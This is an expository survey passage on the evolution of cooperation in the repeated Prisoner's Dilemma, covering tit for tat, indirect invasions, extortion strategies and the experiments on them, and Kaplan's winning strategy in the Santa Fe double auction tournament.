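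Suppose tit for tat has taken over and a few unconditional cooperators appear. They get 600 points from everyone, as tit for tat does, so they are neutral mutants and can become more common by chance. A rare defector gets 204 from each tit for tat player and 1,000 from each unconditional cooperator. If unconditional cooperators make up a share $c$ of the population, the defector averages $204 + 796c$, which is more than 600 once $c$ exceeds 49.7%.

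The defectors then spread, mostly at the expense of the unconditional cooperators. If tit for tat still makes up more than 1/397 of the population when the last unconditional cooperator is gone, it can spread again. In a small population, though, its last few players may disappear by chance before then.

Tit for tat can also lose ground to a more forgiving strategy. Suspicious tit for tat defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. When tit for tat plays against it, the two take turns defecting for the whole match, and each gets 500 points. Tit for two tats ignores the first defection, so both cooperate from the second round on, and tit for two tats gets 597.

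Tit for tat and tit for two tats always cooperate with each other, so tit for two tats earns slightly more as long as a few suspicious players are around. Suspicious players get only 500 points a match against tit for tat and would die out, but mutation, the random appearance of new strategies, keeps producing them. A population that has moved to tit for two tats is much easier to exploit, however, since a player who defects in every other round gets 800 points a match from it.

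### Why no strategy is evolutionarily stable

Axelrod used a weaker standard for stability. He called a strategy collectively stable if no newcomer can earn more against it than it earns against itself, so everyone playing it is a Nash equilibrium. With the usual payoffs, tit for tat meets this standard if the chance of another round is always at least two thirds. He also proved that if a single newcomer can't invade a nice strategy, a cluster of newcomers can't either. He therefore concluded that exploiters can't overcome reciprocity once it is established.

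An evolutionarily stable strategy must also do better than any newcomer that ties with it. Axelrod wrote that the two definitions were equivalent for nice strategies, but they aren't under the strict definition, because unconditional cooperation ties with tit for tat in every pairing. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) credits Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein with the 1984 result that the repeated game has no evolutionarily stable strategy.

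A strategy has to specify what to do in every situation, including ones that never arise when it plays against itself. Tit for tat has a response to defection, but two tit for tat players never defect, so the response never matters between them. Changing this kind of unused response in any pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random, produces a neutral mutant, which earns exactly what the original does against both the original and itself. Constant defection also has neutral mutants, such as suspicious tit for tat, because neither ever cooperates with the other.

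A mutant that behaves identically to the established strategy when the two meet can still do harm, as Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, using the example of tit for two tats and suspicious tit for tat. It is best to forgive a defection from a suspicious player but punish one from an exploiter, so no fixed response is right for both. For any established strategy, there is therefore some mix of rare opponents against which a nearly identical strategy does better. According to Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, the proof applies with the usual payoffs whenever the chance of another round is above one third, and Lorberbaum extended it in 1994 to strategies that choose at random. Boyd and Lorberbaum wrote that the result casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions.

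Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument needs the twin and the third strategy to be present together. García and van Veelen's *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) deals with newcomers that arrive one after the other. It proves that if the game is likely enough to continue, then for every equilibrium there is a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage it would not otherwise have. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion. Unconditional cooperators let defectors into a tit for tat population in this way. Axelrod's theorem about clusters is still correct, but it doesn't rule out indirect invasions because it only covers newcomers who all play the same strategy.

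Indirect invasions can also move a population away from defection. Suspicious tit for tat can drift into a population of constant defectors. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the opponent gets 597 points against suspicious tit for tat but only 198 against a constant defector. Everyone else earns 200, so the newcomer scores higher once suspicious players exceed 2/399 of the population, about half a percent.

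The thresholds depend heavily on the length of the game. The right-hand column of the table shows the thresholds, calculated the same way, for the game in García and van Veelen's 2018 simulations. That game lasts four rounds on average, and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4 instead of 5.

| Event | 200 rounds | Four rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat spreads among constant defectors | above 0.25% tit for tat | above 17% tit for tat |
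| The strategy that cooperates twice spreads among constant defectors | above 0.5% suspicious tit for tat | above 26% suspicious tit for tat |
| A defector gains among tit for tat players | above 49.7% unconditional cooperators | above 56% unconditional cooperators |

In the long game, defection is far easier to leave than cooperation. In the short game, the difference is much smaller.

### Watching populations change

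A proof that a way out exists doesn't show how often populations take it, so García and van Veelen simulated evolution with strategies represented as finite state automata. An automaton has a list of states, each with a move and a rule for which state comes next after the opponent cooperates or defects. Tit for tat needs two states. The number of states was unlimited, so strategies of any complexity could evolve.

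Every run began with a population of constant defectors. In each generation, the players met in random pairs and played a game in which each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. The next generation copied strategies with probabilities proportional to their payoffs. About one player in 10,000 mutated, which added or deleted a state or changed a move or a transition. In populations of 512 and 1,024, average payoffs kept swinging between levels close to full cooperation and levels close to full defection.

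The researchers needed a way to tell when a population had left an equilibrium, since a few mutants are always around. They looked for the smallest number of strategies that made up at least 90% of the population. If one strategy was enough, they treated the population as playing that strategy. To check whether the strategy was a Nash equilibrium, they calculated the highest payoff any opponent could get against it. If the strategy got that much against a copy of itself, it was an equilibrium.

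The 90% threshold is a compromise. A higher one would count every short-lived mutant as a departure, and a lower one would hide stable mixtures of two strategies.

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that large populations spent almost all their time at Nash equilibria. The measured time is a minimum, because the check for equilibrium works only when a single strategy dominates. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the transitions out of equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. The paper gives the total time at equilibria but not how long each one lasted, so it can't show whether cooperative equilibria last longer than the others.

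The simulations are good evidence that populations usually leave an equilibrium through indirect invasion, at least when games are short and players never make mistakes.

### What mistakes change

When players can make mistakes, every situation sometimes arises, even between two copies of the same strategy. So a strategy that differs from the common one only in some unusual situation no longer ties with it. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) used this to answer the result Boyd had proved with Lorberbaum two years earlier. It showed that if there is always some chance of a mistake, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

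Ordinary tit for tat fails this condition. Suppose that one of two tit for tat players defects by accident. If the other retaliates, its payoff alternates between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 a round. If it lets the defection pass, both go back to getting 3, so tit for tat isn't the best reply to itself after a mistake. Boyd showed that a modified version of tit for tat meets the condition, and so does constant defection, so mistakes can stabilize either cooperation or defection.

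This doesn't contradict García and van Veelen's theorem, which is about players who carry out their strategies without error. The size of the penalty matters, because if mistakes are very rare, an unusual response barely lowers a player's payoff, and chance can still make it common in a finite population.

### From tit for tat to win-stay, lose-shift

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund let players make mistakes in their simulations from the start. Brembs describes their 1992 simulation, which works much like Axelrod's ecological run. Each strategy is defined by its probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and its probability of cooperating after the opponent defects. Nowak and Sigmund chose 99 strategies at random, added one very close to tit for tat, and let each strategy's share of the population rise or fall with its payoff.

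Strategies close to constant defection spread first, because there were many players to exploit. Once those players were gone, the defectors mostly met one another, and the strategy close to tit for tat, rare until then, took over. Generous tit for tat, which always cooperates after cooperation and after a third of the opponent's defections, then replaced it.

Generous tit for tat can safely forgive at most one third of defections. A player who defects once against a steady cooperator gains 2 points, but loses 3 if the other player retaliates in the next round. If the chance of retaliation is two thirds, the expected loss is also 2, so the defection gains nothing. If retaliation were any less likely, defecting would bring a net gain. Nowak and Sigmund wrote of tit for tat that its "strictness is salutary for the community, but harms its own." Like tit for tat, extortion strategies, which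 hold the opponent's score below their own, can be a temporary stage in evolution.

In 1993 Nowak and Sigmund let strategies respond to the player's own last move as well as the opponent's, and added a new random strategy every 100 generations on average. In more than 80% of the 40 simulations, the eventual winner was close to win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0.

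If one of two win-stay, lose-shift players defects by accident, it gets 5 and keeps defecting, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch, so cooperation is back two rounds after the mistake. Against an unconditional cooperator, an accidental defection also earns 5, so win-stay, lose-shift keeps defecting. This blocks the usual route to collapse, because unconditional cooperators no longer score as well as the established strategy and can't spread by drift.

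Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against constant defection. It alternates between cooperating and defecting and averages 0.5 a round, while the defector averages 3, the same as win-stay, lose-shift gets against itself. In the run that Brembs describes in detail, the winning version cooperated after mutual defection with a probability of 0.946 instead of 1. That lowers the defector's average to about 2.94, which is enough to prevent constant defection from invading.

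In the same run, tit for tat was still necessary to displace defectors. They dominated until about generation 92,000, when a strategy like tit for tat invaded and a generous version replaced it. More forgiving strategies then drifted in, and defection returned. Tit for tat invaded again, and this time win-stay, lose-shift followed and lasted until the simulation ended at generation 10 million. The return of defection followed the path of an indirect invasion, more than twenty years before García and van Veelen's theorem.

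Tit for tat's long dominance depended on which rivals were available. Nowak and Sigmund also simulated 16 strategies that respond to the last round in a fixed way, apart from rare mistakes, and constantly added a small amount of each to the population. At some rates of addition, the strategies' shares of the population fluctuated chaotically. Tit for tat gave way to win-stay, lose-shift and a more forgiving strategy. A parasitic strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection invaded those two, constant defectors replaced it, and tit for tat replaced the defectors. When mistakes were frequent, the fluctuations stopped and defection dominated.

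### How long cooperation lasts

Even if no strategy is perfectly stable, some are harder to displace than others. In work published in 1997, the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak compared strategies by the share of the population each needs to hold its position. They found that strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate need the smallest share, and that constant defection needs the largest. The 200-round examples fit this pattern. Tit for tat keeps defectors out as long as it has a little over half of the population, while constant defection fails as soon as tit for tat passes 1/397 of the population. Their result preserves part of Axelrod's argument, because it makes cooperation the easiest state to reach and keep, though not a permanent one.

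Recent simulations measure how long each state lasts. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) accept that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable when mutants are varied, but they find that mutation affects cooperation and defection differently and on balance promotes cooperation. Their populations had at most 200 players.

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, extended the work to much larger populations. He measured how long populations stayed cooperative or defecting in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a benefit. The cost was 95% of the benefit, so cooperation gained the players very little. He counted a population as cooperative from when its average payoff rose above 90% of the maximum until it fell below 70%, and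 as defecting from when it fell below 10% until it rose above 30%. These gaps keep small fluctuations from counting as changes of state.

With 1,000 players and strong selection, how much the population cooperated depended on the mutation rate. When fewer than one player in 10,000 mutated per generation, the population spent more time defecting than cooperating. When between 0.5% and 5% mutated, it cooperated nearly all the time. Above 5%, mutation outweighed selection, and cooperation stayed at an intermediate level.

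More mutation shortens the periods of defection, because defection lasts until mutation produces strategies like tit for tat. Cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift towards being too lenient, the same weakness that lets defectors into a tit for tat population. With 100 players, more mutation ends cooperation sooner, but with 500 or 1,000 players, cooperative periods last about as long or longer, because mutation maintains a varied mix of strategies that slows the drift. Moves in these simulations went wrong at least once in 10,000 times, and cooperation still ended by drift, so mistakes that rare don't provide much of the stability that Boyd found.

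The result depends on which mutants appear. Nowak drew most of them from near the extremes, so after a given outcome a player would almost always or almost never cooperate. When he drew them evenly from all possible strategies, populations did much worse. His players also remembered only the last one or two rounds. García and van Veelen did not limit memory and still found cycles. They concluded that how a population explores new strategies matters more for cooperation than how sophisticated the strategies are.

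## Extortion strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent. In 2012 the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described strategies that no opponent can outscore in a long match. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, they proved that a player who remembers only the last round can force a straight-line relation between the two players' scores, whatever the opponent does. The line can be chosen so that most of the gains from cooperation go to that player.

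Press found the first of these strategies by accident. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, he recalls that his program to search for stable strategies kept crashing. He had assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, and the program crashed wherever this was false. Dyson sent him the general result a day later.

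### How one player fixes the relation between two scores

Press and Dyson's strategies consist of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. In their main example, the probabilities are 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the opponent defected, 7/26 after only the opponent cooperated, and 0 after both defected. Over a long match, a player who uses this strategy, the extortioner, enforces

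$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1),$$

where $s_X$ is the extortioner's average score per round and $s_Y$ is the opponent's. Mutual defection pays 1, so the extortioner's surplus over that payoff is three times the opponent's.

Press and Dyson called these strategies zero-determinant strategies because their proof relies on making a certain determinant equal zero. *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives a proof without determinants, and the table shows that proof applied to the example.

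| Previous round | Extortioner's surplus minus three times the opponent's | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the opponent defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

In each row, the extortioner's chance of cooperating next is its last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, plus 1/26 of the middle column. The middle column therefore determines how much the extortioner's rate of cooperation rises or falls from one round to the next. Because that rate must stay between 0 and 1, the rises and falls nearly cancel over a long match. After 200 rounds, the expected average of the middle column is within 0.13 points of zero, and it approaches zero as the match continues, which gives the equation above.

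This argument holds however the opponent chooses moves, so a longer memory doesn't help the opponent escape. Other probabilities of cooperating produce other linear relationships between the two players' scores. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had already shown in 1997 that some strategies hold the opponent's score at a fixed value between 1 and 3. If the factor of three is reduced to one, both players get the same score, and tit for tat is one of the strategies that enforce this.

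The opponent can still choose where on the line the two scores fall. A constant defector soon brings both players down to 1 a round. Against an unconditional cooperator, the extortioner cooperates in seven rounds out of eleven and averages 41/11, or about 3.73, while the cooperator averages 21/11, or about 1.91. The opponent scores highest by always cooperating, although every point it gains gives the extortioner three. Press and Dyson also simulated an extortioner with a factor of five against opponents who changed their strategy in small steps, always towards a higher score. In their main illustration, all ten runs ended with the extortioner at its maximum of 3.94 and the opponent at 1.59.

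Press and Dyson called such an opponent "evolutionary", meaning someone who improves their own score without considering how the extortioner might respond. An opponent who does consider this could refuse to cooperate, accepting a loss in the hope that the extortioner will settle for less. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. If the extortioner has fixed their strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing is pointless.

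Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the word "evolutionary" in the Edge discussion. They wrote that a single opponent who learns is adapting, whereas evolution happens in populations, where a successful strategy becomes more common and so meets copies of itself more often.

### When extortioners meet each other

Two extortioners can each have three times the other's surplus only if both surpluses are zero. The surpluses end up at zero because neither player ever cooperates after a round of mutual defection, so from the first such round each gets 1 per round for the rest of the match.

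Suppose a large population contains only extortioners, with share $x$, and unconditional cooperators. On average, an extortioner earns $x + \tfrac{41}{11}(1-x)$ and a cooperator earns $\tfrac{21}{11}x + 3(1-x)$. The extortioner earns more when

$$\tfrac{8}{11}(1-x) > \tfrac{10}{11}x, \quad\text{or}\quad x < \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

Extortioners therefore spread when they are rare and decline once they pass 44% of the population. This is negative frequency dependence, as in Hawk–Dove. When 90% of the population are extortioners, an extortioner earns about 1.27 a round and a cooperator about 2.02, even though an extortioner still outscores each cooperator it meets, 3.73 to 1.91. At the balance point both earn about 2.52, less than the 3 everyone would earn without extortioners.

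The balance between cooperators and extortioners holds only while nobody plays anything else. A constant defector gets 5 from each cooperator and 1 from each extortioner. When 4/9 of the population are extortioners, that averages 3.22, so defectors would invade.

### Second in matches won, 18th in score

Soon after Press and Dyson's paper, the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran an Axelrod-style round robin of 19 strategies. The entrants included EXTORT-2, an extortioner with a factor of two, and ZDGTFT-2, a generous zero-determinant strategy. ZDGTFT-2 is defined relative to the 3 points of mutual cooperation, rather than the 1 point of mutual defection used for EXTORT-2. If the opponent's score falls short of 3 by some amount, ZDGTFT-2's score falls short by twice as much. It could therefore outscore its opponent only if both scored above 3, which is impossible.

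Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* lists where most of the entrants finished. The table shows a selection.

| Strategy | Rank by average score | Rank by matches won |
|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2 | 1st | 16th |
| Generous tit for tat | 2nd | 18th |
| Tit for two tats | 3rd | last |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 7th | 13th |
| Joss | 16th | 4th |
| EXTORT-2 | 18th | 2nd |

The three strategies with the most points all finished near the bottom on wins. Dyson, who was skeptical of the game as a model of how cooperation evolved, concluded from these results that "the strategy that is best for outcome is worst for evolution". He was measuring evolutionary success by matches won. Under the replicator equation, however, a strategy grows according to its average payoff, so in a large population its success depends on points rather than wins.

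The tournament is weak evidence about generous strategies in general. Stewart and Plotkin chose the field themselves, and they left some details of the tournament and strategies unclear, so the Axelrod-Python developers had to guess several of them. But two later results agree with theirs. ZDGTFT-2 also came first when Knight and colleagues added the 2012 entrants to Axelrod's second tournament. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* examined a tournament of 204 strategies and found that the ones with the most wins behaved extortionately, while the top scorers did not extort one another.

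### Extortion in large populations

No strategy can resist every possible sequence of mutants, but extortioners are vulnerable even to a single type. Two extortioners each earn only 1 a round when they play each other, and any opponent that sometimes cooperates can earn more than that against an extortioner. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, concluded that an extortioner with a finite factor can never be evolutionarily stable.

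Adami and Hintze's best-known simulation used a different zero-determinant strategy, a score-setter that fixes its opponent's score at 2 instead of extorting a share. Against win-stay, lose-shift it earns 27/11, or about 2.45, and so outscores its opponent. But two score-setters earn only 2 each when they play each other, while two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each. If score-setters have a share $z$ of the population, a win-stay, lose-shift player earns $3 - z$, which is $\tfrac{6}{11}(1-z)$ more than a score-setter earns. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore does better at every mix of the two, and there is no threshold like 4/9. In the simulations, which had 1,024 players, the score-setters died out whether they started with 40% or 60% of the population.

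Adami and Hintze then started populations with only score-setters and let the strategies mutate. Within about 500 generations, the populations had evolved into a forgiving type that cooperates about 42% of the time after mutual defection. Without mutation, the score-setter does slightly better than this cooperator. With mutation, it lost because most of its mutants no longer fix anyone's score, and the score-setter generally does badly against such mutants when they defect.

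The score-setter can survive if it recognizes copies of itself. If it cooperates with players who carry the same tag and sets everyone else's score at 2, it earns 3 from its copies and 0.75 from constant defectors, who earn 2 from it and 1 from each other. It then spreads once it makes up more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also learn to recognize and cooperate with one another, the threshold rises to 69%. Adami and Hintze expected any such advantage to be short-lived, because opponents can imitate the tag.

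### Why very small populations are different

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion can persist if the population is small enough. This is because players don't play against themselves, so in a small population each one meets its own type noticeably less often.

One worked example has two win-stay, lose-shift players and three extortioners with an extortion factor of 100. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3. Two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 2 each when they play each other, but when one plays an extortioner, it earns 0.01 and the extortioner earns 1.13. In a large population with the same 40:60 mix, win-stay, lose-shift earns 0.81 on average and extortion earns 0.45. In the group of five, each win-stay, lose-shift player meets only one other player of its own kind and three extortioners, so it earns 0.51 on average, while each extortioner earns 0.57.

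Population size moves the 4/9 threshold in the same way. If $k$ of $N$ players are extortioners and the rest cooperate unconditionally, an extortioner earns more than a cooperator as long as $k < (4N+11)/9$. Extortioners therefore stay ahead when they number up to three out of five players, or five out of ten, but only up to 445 out of 1,000. With two players, one of each kind, neither ever meets a copy of itself, which is the situation Press and Dyson analyzed.

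In a population of any size, selection favors strategies that score higher on average than the rest. In a population of two, that means beating the opponent. In a population of a thousand, beating one opponent barely changes a strategy's average, and what it earns against copies of itself matters much more once it is common.

Hilbe and colleagues tested which strategies evolve when none are chosen in advance. They introduced ten million random mutants, one after another, from among all strategies that remember one round, and measured whether the population was close to extortion more often than chance would predict. With their own payoffs, selection favored extortion only in populations of up to about 10, and populations of more than 20 spent over 98% of the time close to win-stay, lose-shift. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, selection favored extortion in populations of up to about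 20. When they let players meet themselves, small populations no longer favored extortion, which supports their explanation.

Extortioners can still influence a large population before other strategies replace them. Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players that began as constant defectors, whom a few win-stay, lose-shift players couldn't displace. An extortioner earns exactly what a defector earns among defectors, so extortioners can become common by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift players then earn more than the extortioners and take over. Extortion is therefore a route to cooperation, through an indirect invasion of the kind that García and van Veelen describe. Tit for tat works slightly better as the intermediate strategy. Stewart and Plotkin similarly found that generous strategies replace extortioners in large populations, in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in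 the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013).

Extortion can also last if extortioners and their victims belong to separate populations, because then extortioners never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts, each with 20 symbionts, organisms that live in or on the host. When both evolved at the same speed, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 200 times faster, the hosts became extortioners, and their surplus was more than ten times the symbionts'. The faster population adapts to whatever the slower one is doing, so a slow host is like Press and Dyson's player who fixes a strategy and leaves the opponent to adapt to it.

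Within a single population, the success of extortion also depends on who meets whom and how players change strategy. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) let players interact only with their neighbors. Extortion disappeared when players copied neighbors who were doing better. It could persist when players instead judged a new strategy by what it would earn against their current neighbors, provided that the temptation to defect was large or some players had many more neighbors than others.

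### How people respond to extortion

In theory, a person facing a fixed extortioner should cooperate fully. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this with 60 students in Germany. Each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous, without knowing how long the game would last or that the opponent was a program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. The stronger extortioner had an extortion factor of three. Against a fully cooperative person, it would have averaged about 37 cents a round, while a generous program would have averaged 30.

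Both extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against, and both generous programs earned less. But the extortioners averaged only 19.2 and 20.8 cents a round, while the generous programs averaged 23.5 and 23.7, over 18% more overall. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortioners and 67.7% against the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

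A person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often against the stronger extortioner earned about 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by about 2.9 cents. To explain why people held back, Hilbe and colleagues thought a wish for fairness was more likely than a lack of time to learn that cooperating earned more. People did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, whose rules were just as complicated and gave similar incentives. More than half of the participants also said that equality had influenced their decisions.

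*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that the extortionate program instead earned more than the generous one when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer. After people learned how the game worked, they cooperated about equally often with both programs, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended up with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation gives. A person who knows the opponent is a machine has less reason to expect that refusing to cooperate will change its behavior. The 2014 result is therefore good evidence about short games against an opponent who might be human, but not about extortion in general.

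People also try extortion themselves. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion worked only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium, and that cooperation broke down elsewhere. Unequal power also helps extorters. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the stronger players could replace a partner, and those who extorted earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't.

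In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people played against one another, and those who behaved like extortioners earned more than their partners but less than people who behaved generously. Extortion became more profitable than generosity only when the experimenters added a €10 bonus for earning more than one's partner.

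## The winning program of the Santa Fe trading tournament

Extortioners do well only while others cooperate, and a trading program by the economist Todd Kaplan depended on its rivals in a similar way. It let other programs bid against each other, then bought or sold once they had almost agreed on a price. The program won a tournament, partly inspired by Axelrod's, that the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico, ran in 1990 and 1991.

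### A market in which both sides call prices

In a double auction, such as a stock exchange, buyers call out bids while sellers call out offers, and a trade happens when someone accepts a price from the other side. The tournament's manual, the Santa Fe Institute's *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), sets out a simplified version. Each program played a buyer or a seller of up to four tokens, an imaginary good. A buyer's profit on a token was its private value for that token minus the price, and a seller's was the price minus its private cost. The organizers planned to divide $10,000 among the entrants in proportion to their profits, so beating a particular opponent earned nothing by itself.

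The values changed from round to round. Chen's *Evolving Bargaining Strategies with Genetic Programming* describes how the software calculated each one by adding random numbers. One number was the same for every trader, and another was added only for buyers, which tended to put their values above the sellers' costs. In one type of game, the shared number could be anything from 0 to 728, while the number drawn separately for each token was at most 27. The going price could therefore change greatly between rounds, and a program could judge it only from its own values and the other traders' behavior.

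Economists compare such markets with the competitive equilibrium, the price at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), an experiment with language models as traders, uses a simple case. Eleven buyers have maximum prices of $0.75, $1.00 and so on up to $3.25, and eleven sellers have the same series of minimum prices. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade, and together they earn $7.50, the most this market can yield. A market's efficiency is its traders' actual profit as a percentage of that maximum. Miller, Palmer and Rust reported in 1992 that prices at Santa Fe typically converged to the equilibrium and that efficiency was nearly 100%.

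### Letting others close the gap

The manual gives the example of a seller whose first token cost her 100. She opens with an offer of 410, while the best bid is 75. Two steps later, her offer of 250 is the lowest and the highest bid is 175. She accepts the bid and earns 75. If the buyer had accepted her offer instead, she would have earned 150. Whoever accepts gives up the gap between the bid and the offer, so traders benefit from waiting while others narrow it, but somebody else may take the deal first.

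The manual's writers foresaw that a program might "hang behind" the leaders and jump in just before a trade, but they thought this would require good knowledge of how the others were likely to behave. Kaplan's program managed with very little. Posada and López-Paredes (2008), in *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions*, give its rule. A Kaplan buyer stays silent until one of these conditions holds, and then bids as much as the lowest current offer:

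- The offer is below the lowest price of the previous period.
- The offer is below the highest price of the previous period, the gap between bid and offer is small, and the purchase would bring at least a minimum profit.
- The period is almost over.

A Kaplan seller follows the same rule in reverse. In Posada and López-Paredes's simulations, a small gap meant 1.25% to 3.75% of the offer. If the lowest offer is 200, a Kaplan buyer waiting for the gap to close lets the others bid until the best bid is within 2.5 to 7.5 of that offer. Under the Santa Fe rules, only the highest bidder could accept an offer, and a buyer who bids the full offer price normally becomes the highest bidder.

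Apart from its own values and the clock, this program uses only the gap between other traders' bids and offers and the prices of their trades in the previous period, and it makes no forecast of its own.

Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994), in *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, compared 30 programs from the tournament and found that the winner, a simple rule, significantly outperformed programs that predicted prices statistically, optimized explicitly or learned. This held in a wide range of trading environments. *A Comparison of Effective Trading Agents in Double Auction Markets*, by Chen and Tai, reports that Rust and colleagues classified the winner as simple, non-random, non-predictive, non-optimizing and non-adaptive. Other programs with all of those traits did badly, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the win.

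This is good evidence that the rule works in many kinds of market, but it doesn't show whether the rule still works when many of the traders use it.

### When most traders wait

If every trader waits for someone else to name a price, nobody trades and everyone earns nothing. A Kaplan trader does well when its strategy is rare, so its profit must fall at some point as the strategy becomes more common.

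A payoff matrix with one entry per pair of strategies can't show where. All the traders in a market deal with one another at once, so what a Kaplan buyer earns from a particular seller depends on who else is bidding. Phelps, McBurney and Parsons, in *A Novel Method for Strategy Acquisition*, describe what researchers use instead. They simulate the market many times for each possible mix of strategies and record the average profit of each strategy in that mix. They can then put those averages into the replicator equation and see where the population would go. The number of mixes grows fast. With $n$ traders and $j$ strategies it is

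$$\frac{(n+j-1)!}{n!\,(j-1)!},$$

which is 28 for six traders and three strategies, and 231 for twenty traders.

Posada and López-Paredes explored the full range of mixes for ten buyers and ten sellers, who could use Kaplan's strategy, ZIP or GD. ZIP, short for Zero-Intelligence Plus, widens its profit margin after its orders succeed and narrows it after they fail. GD, named after Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut, uses recent bids and offers to estimate the chance that each price would be accepted, then picks the price with the highest expected profit.

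Kaplan traders earned more than ZIP and GD traders in every mix. Prices converged to the equilibrium when fewer than half of the traders used Kaplan's rule. When half or more did, prices failed to converge and the market collapsed, unless the Kaplan traders were evenly split between buyers and sellers. This exception can't extend to a market with only Kaplan traders, because nobody would post a price. Similarly, defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma earn more than cooperators in every mix, but everyone earns less as defection spreads.

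In simulations with ten Kaplan buyers and ten GD sellers, the buyers profited at the sellers' expense. In one simulation, buyers should have earned nothing at the equilibrium price and sellers 1,500 in total, but the Kaplan buyers took the sellers' entire profit. The buyers named no prices, so the sellers could only compete with one another by lowering their offers. Vernon Smith, who pioneered laboratory markets, had similarly found in 1962 that trades between people tend to go against the side that has to name the prices.

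Posada and López-Paredes then let traders change strategy between periods. Under one rule, traders who earned less than average were likely to copy whichever strategy had earned the most. The market filled with Kaplan traders and prices did not settle. When all sellers had the same costs, the typical gap between trade prices and the equilibrium price rose from 1% to about 9% over fifteen periods.

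Under the other rule, a trader whose profit had dropped used the prices it had seen to estimate what it would have earned with each strategy. Prices then converged. In the market with matching supply and demand, the three strategies earned similar profits, and none of them took over. This is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's lead in every fixed mix, unless that lead was small in the mixes the traders ended up in. The result does show that a strategy can be the most profitable in every mix and still not spread, if traders don't judge strategies by what others earn.

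Kaplan's first place also depended on the contest. Chen and Tai ran a market modeled on the Santa Fe one, with four buyers and four sellers drawn at random from eleven strategies. Across 1,000 such line-ups, GD earned the most. They then added a trader that evolved its own bidding rules by keeping and recombining the ones that had earned more. Given enough trading days, it overtook GD in two of the three versions they describe. Chen and Tai had to modify many of the strategies to fit their market, so this isn't an exact replay of the tournament. Their results conflict with Posada and López-Paredes's on whether Kaplan beats GD, but the two experiments used different opponents and trading rules.

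### The search for the best algorithm

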